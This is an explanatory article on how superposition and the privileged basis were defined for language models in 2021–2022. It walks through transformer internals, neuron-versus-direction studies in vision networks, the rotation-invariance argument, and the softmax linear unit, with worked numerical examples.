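# How superposition and the privileged basis were formalized for language models, 2021 to 2022

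## Features, neurons and the parts of a transformer

In superposition, a layer of a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in German". A privileged basis is a coordinate system that something in the network, usually its design, makes special. Both ideas belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a trained network's algorithm from the numbers inside it, and both grew out of work on networks that classify images. Between December 2021 and the end of 2022, a group at the AI company Anthropic defined them for language models, changed a model's design to make its neurons easier to interpret, and trained networks small enough to draw.

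### Vectors, directions and bases

For a given input, each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, called its activation vector, which the next layer uses to compute its own. If a layer produces only two numbers, its activation vectors can be drawn as arrows on a sheet of paper, with (3, 4) going three units to the right and four up. Real layers produce thousands of numbers, but the same geometry holds.

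A direction is a vector of length 1. The dot product, or projection, measures how much of an activation vector lies along a direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For the vector (3, 4) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, which is the vector's whole length. For the direction (−0.8, 0.6), at a right angle to the first, it is 0.

A basis is a set of directions that can be combined to build every vector in exactly one way. The obvious basis here is (1, 0) and (0, 1), in which the arrow has the coordinates 3 and 4. Another basis is (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), in which the same arrow has the coordinates 5 and 0. A rotation turns every arrow by the same angle and preserves all lengths and the angles between arrows. Rotating the first basis can produce the second.

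A linear map computes each output as a dot product, a weighted sum of its inputs. Rotating the activations and the weights together leaves every dot product unchanged. For example, weights of (0.6, 0.8) applied to activations of (3, 4) give 5. If the axes are rotated so that the first points along (3, 4), the weights become (1, 0) and the activations become (5, 0), which again give 5. But rotation can change the result of a function that acts on each number separately. The most common such function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU turns (−4, 3) into (0, 3), but on the rotated axes the same vector is (0, 5), which ReLU doesn't change. The choice of axes therefore matters wherever such a function acts, and this is the usual source of a privileged basis.

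### Features and neurons

A neuron is one coordinate of an activation vector, in a layer whose coordinates the architecture singles out. A feature doesn't have to correspond to a single neuron. Suppose German text moves the two-number layer along (0.6, 0.8) and computer code moves it along (−0.8, 0.6). Strongly German text then gives (3, 4), and a long stretch of code gives (−4, 3). The second neuron is high in both cases, so it can't be labeled the German neuron or the code neuron, even though the layer represents the two features in perpendicular directions.

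In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three "speculative claims" about neural networks, the first of which was that features are directions, and only sometimes single neurons. Their glossary defines a feature as any function that assigns a number to an input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found this too loose because it makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", though it looks much more like a mixture of two. They considered restricting the term to properties that people can understand, but that would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding network might represent and no chemist has yet named. They tentatively defined a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They conceded that this is slightly circular. It also depends on networks that nobody has trained, and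 the definition remains in dispute.

However features are defined, the working assumption is that a layer represents them by adding vectors. If features 1 and 2 have directions W₁ and W₂ and are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, with another term for each additional feature present. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". Only the addition of features is linear, and computing a feature's strength, such as whether a text is in German, may take a lot of nonlinear computation.

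### Inside a transformer block

GPT-3 and most language models since are transformers. Such a model receives text as tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer in a form that suits reverse engineering, and the later Anthropic papers build on its vocabulary.

Each token starts out as a vector, its embedding, taken from a lookup table. That vector becomes the residual stream, which runs through the whole model. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. At the end, a linear map turns it into a score for every possible next token.

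The layers come in blocks, each with an attention layer and then an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"). Attention moves information between tokens. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head takes three steps:

1. It multiplies every token's stream vector by a matrix to get a much shorter one, often of 64 or 128 numbers.
2. For each token, it takes a weighted average of these short vectors over that token and the ones before it. The weights are the attention pattern.
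3. It multiplies the average by a second matrix, which restores the original size, and adds the result to the stream.

All of this is linear when the attention pattern is held fixed, but the pattern itself is nonlinear. The model computes it by taking dot products between tokens and passing them through a softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1.

The MLP layer works on one token at a time. It takes the stream vector x, computes a = GeLU(W_I x), and adds W_O a to the stream. W_I typically produces a vector with four times as many entries as x, and W_O reduces it to the original number. GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, acts on each entry separately. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into values close to zero. The entries of a are called the neurons of a language model.

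LayerNorm comes before both layers. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. Subtracting the mean is a linear step, and the scale and shift can merge into the next matrix. The remaining step, the division, multiplies the whole vector by a single number, so it changes the vector's length but not its direction.

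| Step | Linear? | Acts on each coordinate separately? |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm: division by the standard deviation | No | No, one factor for the whole vector |
| Attention: computing the pattern | No | No, the softmax runs across tokens |
| Attention: moving information with a given pattern | Yes | No |
| MLP: the maps W_I and W_O | Yes | No |
| MLP: GeLU | No | Yes |

GeLU is the only operation that is both nonlinear and applied to each coordinate separately, and it acts inside the MLP layer, never on the residual stream. In principle, one could therefore rotate the stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing any prediction. However, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) starts from evidence that the stream's coordinates are not arbitrary in practice.

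### Readable neurons and polysemantic ones

A neuron need not have a meaning that a person could state. The best evidence that some do comes from curve detectors, neurons in an early layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Images optimized to excite such a neuron show curves, and so do the photographs that excite it most. It responds to artificial curves at its preferred angle and hardly at all to straight lines or sharp corners. Rotating a picture makes one detector stop responding and the detector for the next angle start. The other three arguments concern the weights. Those leading into the neuron can be read as a method for detecting curves, later neurons for circles and spirals use its output, and weights that the researchers set by hand on the same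 plan largely reproduced its behaviour. They granted that they might have missed some rare second trigger, but most claims about single neurons rest on far less evidence.

The same network contains a neuron that responds to cat heads, to the fronts of cars and to paws. Images optimized to excite the neuron show whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, each distinct from the others, which suggests that the neuron isn't detecting a shared texture or shape. Neurons like this one, which respond to several unrelated features, are polysemantic; a neuron that responds to a single feature is monosemantic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Softmax Linear Units* that a paw and a car may have a deep likeness that people fail to see, but they think this is the less simple explanation. Polysemantic neurons make reverse engineering harder. If a neuron with five meanings feeds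 another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections, which nobody can consider one at a time.

The Circuits articles, a series on InceptionV1 and similar networks that *Zoom In* opened in 2020, based a conjecture on such neurons. One layer of InceptionV1 has a clean car detector, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has none, and the network instead spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. Since the network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them again, Olah and colleagues concluded that the mixing did not come from two computations being tangled by accident. They called it superposition and proposed that it saves neurons by letting the two features share them. A later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear together.

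This was weak evidence for superposition. The mixing in one circuit could also arise if features merely fail to line up with neurons. In the German-and-code example, both neurons respond to both features, but with only two features in two dimensions, tilted axes separate them completely. Superposition is the stronger claim that a layer carries more features than it has neurons, so no choice of axes can give every feature its own coordinate. As late as June 2022, *Softmax Linear Units* reported that researchers treated superposition as the default hypothesis mainly because it was intuitively appealing.

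### Why more features than neurons could fit

Part of the appeal was geometric. A space of m dimensions holds at most m directions at right angles to one another, but if the angles may deviate slightly from 90 degrees, the maximum number grows exponentially with m. *Toy Models of Superposition* cites the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which shows that many points can be mapped into few dimensions while nearly preserving the distances between them.

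A coin-tossing argument gives the same growth. Make N vectors of length 1 whose entries are all +1/√m or −1/√m, with a coin toss for each sign. The cosine of the angle between two of them is the average of m random signs, which is usually close to zero when m is large. The chance that its absolute value exceeds a tolerance ε is at most 2·exp(−mε²/2). There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so as long as N is no greater than exp(mε²/4), the chance that any pair exceeds the tolerance is below 1, and a set of N nearly orthogonal vectors must exist. For m = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, this guarantees about 72 billion directions. At m = 1,000 it guarantees only twelve, but deliberate constructions do far better. In two dimensions, any three directions include a pair whose cosine is at least 0.5 in absolute value.

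Features whose directions are nearly, but not exactly, orthogonal interfere with each other. Suppose feature A has the direction (1, 0) and feature B has the direction (0.1, 0.995), so that the cosine between them is 0.1. An input that contains B at strength 1 and no A gives the activation vector (0.1, 0.995). Projecting this vector onto (1, 0) to measure A gives 0.1 instead of 0. A false signal this small is tolerable, and a nonlinearity with a suitable threshold can remove it. But if ten features that each overlap with A in this way are active together, each at strength 1, the projection is 1.0, the same as if A itself were active at strength 1.

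How often that happens depends on sparsity. A feature is sparse if it is absent from most inputs, and Elhage and colleagues argue that most features are sparse. For example, few positions in a photograph contain a dog's head, and few words in a text refer to Martin Luther King. Suppose that 1,000 features each have a cosine of +0.1 or −0.1 with A, with random signs, and that each is active independently at strength 1. If each is active in one input out of 1,000, about one is active at any moment and the false signal on A is around 0.1. At one in 100, about ten are active, and since their signs partly cancel, the false signal is typically around 0.3. If each is active half the time, it is around 2.2, more than twice A's own signal. Sparse features are seldom active together, so they do little harm. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, gives conditions under which one can recover a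 sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries.

### The obstacle in language models

Researchers had made progress on vision networks by working out what each neuron responds to, then reading the weights between neurons as an algorithm. Polysemantic neurons made this harder, but enough of the others were readable for the method to work.

Elhage and colleagues reported in December 2021 that they had had little success finding interpretable neurons in the MLP layers of language models. The exception was a group about 5% of the way through the model, many of which responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. MLP layers had looked promising for two reasons. Their nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, which should encourage features to line up with neurons. They also have four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, which should reduce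 the need for features to share neurons.

The following year, *Softmax Linear Units* reported a more encouraging count. Evaluators who spent a minute or two on each neuron found a plausible interpretation for about 35% of those in ordinary models. But they looked only at the passages that activated each neuron most strongly, and a warning later added to the paper notes that a neuron with one meaning when it fires strongly may well have others when it fires weakly. The true share of monosemantic neurons could therefore be much lower.

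The 2021 paper put off studying MLP layers, even though they hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. It developed its methods on transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers.

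## Defining the privileged basis, December 2021

A layer with 256 neurons has 256 coordinate axes, one for each neuron, and infinitely many other directions. Studying a network one neuron at a time makes sense only if the axes are more informative to study than the other directions. In the 2010s, two groups working on image classifiers tested this and reached opposite conclusions.

### Neurons against random directions

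The first experiment in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), a paper now best known for adversarial examples, was about neurons. Researchers usually found out what a neuron responds to by searching a set of images for those that activate it most. If φ(x) is the activation vector for image x, and eᵢ is the axis of neuron i, these are the images with the largest dot product ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩. Szegedy and colleagues ran this search, then repeated it with a random direction v in place of eᵢ.

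They did this for a network that reads handwritten digits and for AlexNet, which classifies photographs. The digits that most strongly activated one neuron shared a round lower stroke, and the digits furthest along one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. For AlexNet, the photographs picked out by neurons and by random directions looked about equally coherent. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole and that the neurons are no better than a random basis.

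The evidence was a few rows of images, judged by eye and without counts. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that the top-ranked images also don't show how a direction behaves on the rest.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the judgment by eye with a score. They merged several image collections into one that covers 1,197 visual concepts, from colors and textures to objects and whole scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. In a convolutional network the same neuron operates at every position of an image, so its activations form a map, which can be compared with the marked regions:

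1. For each neuron, find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the data set.
2. In every image, mark the region where the neuron exceeds that level.
3. For each concept, divide the area that the marked region and the concept share by the area that at least one of them covers.

A neuron counts as a detector for its best-scoring concept if this ratio is above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, but Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds ranked the networks in the same order. A layer's score is the number of different concepts it has detectors for.

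They then took the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places, which has 256 neurons, and applied a random rotation to its activation vectors. The rotated layer had 80% fewer detectors than the original. If most directions corresponded to some concept, as the 2013 result suggested, the number should have stayed about the same. With partial rotations, the number of detectors fell as the angle grew.

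The rotation did not reduce the network's abilities, because the next layer can undo it before doing anything else. In a longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues also checked that a network can learn from rotated activations. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet and retrained the upper ones, which reached 51.9% accuracy on the original activations and 51.7% on the rotated ones. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two further AlexNets, and the number of detectors dropped in both.

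The longer version also suggests that the two groups disagreed because Szegedy and colleagues had looked only at top images. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images for a rotated direction look just as consistent as those for the best neuron, but the rotated direction matches the concept less well over the whole data set.

The rotation test is good evidence that this layer's axes are special compared with random directions, but not that they are the best directions. If a concept were spread over three neurons in a fixed proportion, neither the original axes nor a random rotation of them would be likely to include its direction. A neuron that matches a concept may also matter little to the network. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes an earlier finding that removing neurons selective for one class reduced overall accuracy no more than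 removing other neurons did.

Neither group explained why training should favor the axes. Szegedy and colleagues had cited word vectors as an even stronger case for their view, because these are stable only up to a rotation, so their individual coordinates are unlikely to mean anything. But AlexNet applies ReLU to each neuron, whereas a word vector usually passes only through linear maps, and this difference turned out to matter.

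### A change of coordinates that leaves the output alone

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which Anthropic published on December 22, 2021, defines the privileged basis in a supplementary section at the end. A layer has a privileged basis when some aspect of the model's architecture encourages features to align with the coordinate axes. The standard example is a sparse activation function such as ReLU. The main text uses the term when explaining that the residual stream has no privileged basis and could be freely rotated. Anthropic's 2022 papers extend this argument from rotations to any invertible matrix.

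Let a layer compute a hidden vector h = W₁x, and let a linear readout turn it into the output y = W₂h. Choose a matrix M that has an inverse M⁻¹, so that M⁻¹M changes nothing. Now multiply the first map by M and the second by M⁻¹:

h′ = MW₁x

y′ = W₂M⁻¹h′ = W₂M⁻¹MW₁x = W₂W₁x = y

The new network gives the same output as the old one for every input, but its hidden vector is Mh instead of h. Any loss that depends only on the outputs is the same for both networks, so it can't favor either set of coordinates.

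For a numerical case, let M be the rotation with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Its inverse has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Take the hidden vector h = (2, 1) and the readout weights (3, 1), which give

y = 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7.

The rotated hidden vector is

Mh = (0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1, −0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1) = (2, −1),

and the readout weights, multiplied by M⁻¹, become

(3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8, 3 × (−0.8) + 1 × 0.6) = (2.6, −1.8).

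The output is 2.6 × 2 + (−1.8) × (−1) = 7, as before. The second coordinate changed from 1 to −1, and neither value is more correct.

Adding a ReLU between the two maps makes the networks' outputs differ. In the original network, the ReLU leaves (2, 1) unchanged, so the output is still 7. In the rotated network, it turns (2, −1) into (2, 0), so the output is 2.6 × 2 = 5.2.

No choice of readout weights repairs the rotated network for every input. A second input with h = (1.2, 1.6) gives 3 × 1.2 + 1.6 = 5.2 in the original network. Rotation turns this vector into (2, 0), and ReLU leaves it unchanged. The first input also becomes (2, 0) after rotation and ReLU, so no readout can return 7 for the first input and 5.2 for the second.

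One can reorder the neurons in a ReLU layer, or multiply a neuron by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, without changing what the network computes. Neither operation mixes neurons, so each axis still corresponds to a single neuron. Elhage and colleagues write in *Softmax Linear Units* that the activation function "breaks the symmetry" between the axes and all other directions.

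### Which parts of a transformer have one

The residual stream has no privileged basis by this test because every layer reads from it and writes to it through a matrix. With LayerNorm, the argument holds for rotations but not for every invertible M, because LayerNorm divides each vector by an amount that depends on its length, which rotations preserve but uneven stretches can change. This assumes that LayerNorm's other steps are merged into the neighboring weights.

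The vectors inside an attention head also have no privileged basis. To decide how strongly one token attends to another, a head computes a query vector q for the first and a key vector k for the second and takes their dot product. Applying the same rotation to all queries and keys leaves every dot product unchanged. For the value vectors, one matrix produces them, the head averages them across tokens, and a second matrix transforms the result. The averaging treats all coordinates alike, so the second matrix can undo a rotation introduced by the first.

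At the two ends of the model the coordinates have a meaning by construction. Before the embedding, a token is a one-hot vector, with a 1 at its own place in the vocabulary and zeros everywhere else. At the output, each coordinate is the score of one possible next token. In the notation that Elhage and colleagues set out in 2021, every activation carries a label for whether it has a privileged basis:

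| Activation | What singles out its axes, or fails to | Privileged basis? |
|---|---|---|
| Token as a one-hot vector | Each coordinate is a vocabulary entry | Yes |
| Token embedding and residual stream | Only linear reads and writes, apart from LayerNorm | No |
| Queries and keys | They meet only in a dot product | No |
| Values and head outputs | Linear maps, with averaging across tokens | No |
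| Attention pattern | Softmax; each entry belongs to a pair of tokens | Yes |
| MLP activations | GeLU on each coordinate | Yes |
| Scores for the next token | Each coordinate is a vocabulary entry | Yes |

A token's one-hot vector has a privileged basis because each coordinate stands for a particular token, such as "cat". The embedding matrix turns it into a vector whose coordinates are arbitrary, so the embedding has no privileged basis.

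In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues say they usually reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates in a privileged basis. The residual stream's architecture gives it no such basis, so asking what its 117th coordinate responds to is like asking about a random direction. Researchers can still study such a space, but they must first find directions another way, for instance by subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man". This argument considers only the architecture, and trained residual streams depart from it, as Elhage and colleagues reported in 2023.

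### An incentive without a guarantee

By the invariance argument, if a change of coordinates leaves every output unchanged, the architecture does not favor features aligned with the axes. If the outputs change, the axes are special in some way, but showing that features will align with them also requires examining how the nonlinearity affects features at an angle to the axes.

In the earlier example, the layer represents German text along (0.6, 0.8) and computer code along (−0.8, 0.6). Code at strength 1 gives (−0.8, 0.6), which ReLU turns into (0, 0.6). Projecting this onto the code direction gives 0.36 and onto the German direction 0.48, so a text with no German in it scores higher for German than for code. New readout weights can correct this as long as only one of the features is present. But a text with both, each at strength 1, gives (−0.2, 1.4) before ReLU and (0, 1.4) after it, and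 the corrected weights then give a German strength of 0. ReLU would leave both strengths unchanged if German were represented by the first neuron alone and code by the second, which is the incentive for features to align with neurons.

A privileged basis gives features only an incentive to align with neurons, and other pressures can outweigh it. InceptionV1's activation function acts on each neuron separately, yet Olah and colleagues found one neuron in this vision network that responds to cat heads, car fronts and paws. Alignment can also change while the activation function stays the same. Zhou and colleagues added batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's activations during training, to every convolutional layer of AlexNet. Accuracy went from about 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of concept detectors fell considerably. They guessed that the rescaling makes it easier for the network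 to rotate its axes as it learns.

The number of neurons may matter too. In another variant, Zhou and colleagues removed AlexNet's final fully connected layers and widened the last convolutional layer from 256 neurons to 768. Accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the standard network's, and detectors for many more concepts appeared. Concepts may have been sharing neurons in the smaller layer for lack of room, or that layer may have left some of them out. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 neurons, added few new concepts. Zhou and colleagues thought that either AlexNet could not separate more concepts or recognizing scenes did not require more.

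Elhage and colleagues later called a representation basis-aligned if every feature's direction is a coordinate axis, and partially basis-aligned if each direction involves only a few axes. Both properties depend on the choice of coordinates, so they are meaningful only where the basis is privileged. Superposition can also occur without a privileged basis, as in a word embedding or a residual stream, because a rotation changes neither the number of features nor the number of dimensions. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues expected the pressure toward superposition to be stronger in such representations, since no activation function pulls the features toward the axes.

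*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that if a layer holds more features than dimensions, some feature directions must respond to several features. This limits the benefit of studying directions instead of neurons.

### Reading a model from tokens to tokens

In 2021 Elhage and colleagues had two reasons not to interpret the residual stream directly. It has no privileged basis, and it carries information between far more neurons than it has dimensions. They called the stream a "bottleneck activation", meaning a vector with fewer dimensions than the activations on either side of it. Each MLP layer has four neurons for every dimension of the stream, so the 25 layers before the midpoint of a 50-layer model have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the 25 layers after it have about as many. Elhage and colleagues described these neurons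 as "somehow communicating in superposition" through the stream.

This was a count of neurons, and there may be far fewer features if many neurons carry overlapping information. But there were hints that space was scarce. Some MLP neurons had output weights pointing almost opposite to their input weights, as though they were erasing the information they read. Some attention heads seemed to do the same with information about the current token.

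They avoided both problems by multiplying the matrices together, which removes the stream from the equations. The simplest case is a transformer with no layers, which embeds a token with the matrix W_E and converts the result into scores with the matrix W_U. Its whole computation is the product W_U W_E, a table of how much each current token raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. An entry might reflect that "Obama" often follows "Barack". The embedding between the two matrices has arbitrary coordinates, but rotating it by M changes the product to W_U M⁻¹ M W_E, where the rotation cancels. The table's rows and columns correspond to vocabulary entries, so one can read it without deciding what any coordinate of the embedding means.

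An attention layer adds further terms of the same kind. Write tᵢ for the one-hot vector of the token at position i, and Aᵢⱼ for the weight with which a head at position i attends to position j. Leaving LayerNorm aside, the scores that a one-layer, attention-only model computes at position i are

W_U W_E tᵢ + Σ Aᵢⱼ W_U W_O W_V W_E tⱼ,

where the sum runs over all heads and all positions j up to i, and each head has its own A, W_V and W_O. The attention weights also come from tokens. Before the softmax, the score for attending from i to j is the dot product of query and key, tᵢᵀ W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E tⱼ.

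Each head can thus be described by two tables over pairs of tokens, one for where it attends and one for how an attended token changes the prediction. Every term can be understood without interpreting the residual stream, queries, keys or values. With the attention patterns held fixed at their values from one run, the scores are a linear function of the tokens.

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to read through. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of a one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression, but they found recognizable behavior by searching for the largest entries. Most heads used much of their capacity for copying, which means raising the score of a token that had occurred earlier in the text. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads copied, according to a measure based on eigenvalues.

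The tables also showed the cause of an error. When "keep" appears earlier in the text, a head can raise the chance of both "in mind" and "at bay". But one of its tables links "keep" only to the current word ("in" or "at"), and the other links it only to the next word ("mind" or "bay"), so the head also has to raise the chance of "in bay" and "at mind".

In a two-layer model, the same expansion includes terms in which one head uses the output of another. These terms led to induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Induction heads kept working on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of ordinary text could not help. According to a later correction, a software bug affected the diagram of which heads feed into which. The main link to the induction heads remained, but there were more connections than the diagram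 had shown.

The method cannot pass through an MLP layer, because the GeLU between the layer's two matrices prevents multiplying them together. In a model with a single MLP layer, it still works on either side of each neuron. One product gives the tokens that raise or lower the neuron's activation, and W_U W_O, where W_O is now the MLP layer's output matrix, gives the next tokens that this activation favors. In a deeper model, neurons also feed into other neurons. Multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one gives what the paper calls virtual weights, which connect the two layers directly and don't depend on the residual stream's coordinates. But a virtual weight is useful only if one knows what both neurons represent, and Elhage and colleagues found most of the neurons they examined hard to interpret.

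"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes the limited progress in understanding MLP neurons as a major weakness of the work. In a February 2023 comment, Olah wrote that he and his coauthors had speculated that superposition was the cause, though the paper's 2021 passage on MLP neurons doesn't give one.

### Activations as variables

In an informal note of June 27, 2022, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah explained why readable neurons matter so much. He compared a trained network to a compiled program, which is software in the form a computer runs, with the names and comments removed. The parameters correspond to the program's binary code, the architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations to its memory. A neuron, or a feature's direction, corresponds to a variable.

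The argument starts from the fact that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so nobody can understand a large network by listing what it does for each input. One can study only tiny networks, or only the neighborhood of a single input. A reverse engineer can instead study the network's parameters, which, like a program's code, are a finite description of what it does for all inputs.

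Olah considered the objection that real inputs fill only a small part of the space. He had once been quite hopeful about this idea, but came to think that even that part is far too large. For example, an arbitrary object could enter any photograph from any side, and each possibility adds a dimension.

A reader can't understand the line of code y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for. Similarly, a parameter describes how one activation affects another and has no meaning apart from them. A reverse engineer has to divide a program's memory into variables before naming any of them, and Olah thought that a network's activations need to be divided in the same way. The attention-only models were an exception, like a function that one can describe entirely by its arguments and return value.

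A privileged basis would make the division into variables easier. In most programs, a byte of memory holds one thing rather than eight unrelated bits, partly because processors have instructions that work on whole bytes, which makes it efficient to keep related information together. Olah suggested that activation functions have a similar effect on neurons because they act on one coordinate at a time, which makes it useful to have a feature on one coordinate. If features do line up with neurons, the architecture already separates one variable from the next.

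Olah's other reason for tidy memory, that programmers find it easier to think about, doesn't apply to networks, because nothing in their ordinary training rewards it. The efficiency argument does apply, but efficiency can also favor packing, as when a programmer short of memory stores several unrelated flags in one byte.

Olah argued that reverse engineering seems much harder without readable neurons, as it is for programs with strange memory layouts, but he did not claim it is impossible. He also considered readable variables more important than modularity, the division of a system into separate parts. He wrote that a program written as one enormous function would be difficult to understand, but one whose memory didn't break down into meaningful variables would be "terrifying".

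Polysemantic neurons put language models uncomfortably close to that second case. Researchers could try to find the hidden variables after training, or change the architecture so that more features line up with neurons. Changing the architecture seemed easier to Anthropic's researchers, who described their attempt in a paper published the same day as Olah's note.

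## Softmax linear units, June 2022

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues replaced the GeLU in the transformer's MLP layers with a function that shrinks features spread over many neurons, and left the rest of the model almost unchanged. They hoped that training would then place more features on single neurons. Extending Olah's comparison of neural networks to compiled programs, they argued that people who reverse engineer networks also design the architecture, which is the hardware in this comparison, so they can choose one that makes the programs easier to read. They also expected the new function to make the model's predictions worse. If a layer holds more features than it has neurons, making it harder for features to share neurons should leave room for fewer features.

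### From GeLU to SoLU

GeLU multiplies each neuron's input x by a gate between 0 and 1. The gate is approximately sigmoid(1.7x), where sigmoid(x) = exp(x) / (exp(x) + 1), so it is close to 1 for large positive inputs and close to 0 for large negative ones. It depends on that neuron's input alone. The softmax extends the sigmoid from two competing options to any number, and Elhage and colleagues put it in the sigmoid's place. The result is the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

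SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax linear unit multiplies each neuron's input xᵢ by its softmax weight, giving xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ), where the sum runs over all the neurons in the layer. The weights in a layer add up to 1, so a larger weight for one neuron leaves less for the others.

The paper's examples use a layer of four neurons. For the input (4, 0, 0, 0), the exponentials are 54.6, 1, 1 and 1, which sum to 57.6. The first gate is 54.6/57.6 = 0.948, so the first output is 4 × 0.948 = 3.79. The other three outputs are zero because their inputs are zero. For (1, 1, 1, 1), every gate is 1/4 and every output is 0.25. For (4, 1, 4, 1), the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7, 54.6 and 2.7. The large inputs have gates of about 0.476 and outputs of about 1.91, while the small ones have gates of about 0.024 and outputs of about 0.02. The table adds a fourth vector and the results for GeLU, using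 the sigmoid approximation.

| Input to the activation function | GeLU | SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4.00, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (4.00, 0.85, 4.00, 0.85) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (1.94, 1.94, 1.94, 1.94) | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50) |

SoLU penalizes spreading a feature over several neurons, as a comparison of (4, 0, 0, 0) with (2, 2, 2, 2) shows. Both vectors have length 4, and a rotation can turn one into the other. GeLU returns vectors of length 4.00 and 3.87, so it treats a feature on one neuron almost the same as a feature spread over four. SoLU returns vectors of length 3.79 and 1.00. Both functions give the layer a privileged basis, but SoLU shrinks features that are not aligned with the axes far more than GeLU does.

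Elhage and colleagues had looked for properties that might discourage polysemantic neurons, and SoLU combines several of them. One is lateral inhibition, a neuroscience term for neurons suppressing their neighbors. With GeLU, a neuron whose input is 1 outputs 0.85 regardless of the other neurons in the layer. With SoLU, it outputs 0.25 when the layer's inputs are (1, 1, 1, 1), but only 0.02 when they are (4, 1, 4, 1), because two of its neighbors are strongly active.

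Because the gates add up to 1, at most nine neurons can keep more than a tenth of their input at once, however wide the layer is. The output is therefore approximately sparse, with a few sizable entries and many tiny ones, though SoLU doesn't set any to exactly zero as ReLU does.

SoLU is also superlinear, meaning its output grows faster than its input. If the other three neurons are at 0, an input of 1 gives 0.48 and an input of 2 gives 1.42, about three times as much. If two neurons each have an input of 1 and the other two are at 0, each of the first two gives only 0.37. A network can therefore produce a stronger signal by concentrating it on one neuron.

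The competition also affects features that already have their own neurons. The vector (4, 0, 4, 0) could represent two such features that are both present, and SoLU turns it into (1.96, 0, 1.96, 0). Each feature loses about half its strength because the other is present.

### The price, and the LayerNorm that removed it

Elhage and colleagues measured a model's performance by how large an ordinary model would have to be to reach the same loss. A SoLU model with 1 billion parameters that matched an ordinary model with 2 billion would score 2×. In preliminary experiments, models with SoLU and no other change performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the drop was greater for larger models. That is a large drop in performance for a company that spends millions of dollars on training a single model. They pointed out that a readable model is easy to get if performance doesn't matter, since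 one could replace the whole network with a linear regression.

They then put an additional LayerNorm directly after SoLU, before the layer's second linear map:

f(x) = LN(SoLU(x))

The idea was to correct the scale of the activations and make optimization easier. SoLU's outputs can be very small in a wide layer. For example, if one neuron in a layer of 4,096 has an input of 4 and the others have inputs of 0, its gate is about 0.013 and its output is about 0.05. Its input would have to be about 8.3 for the gate to reach 0.5.

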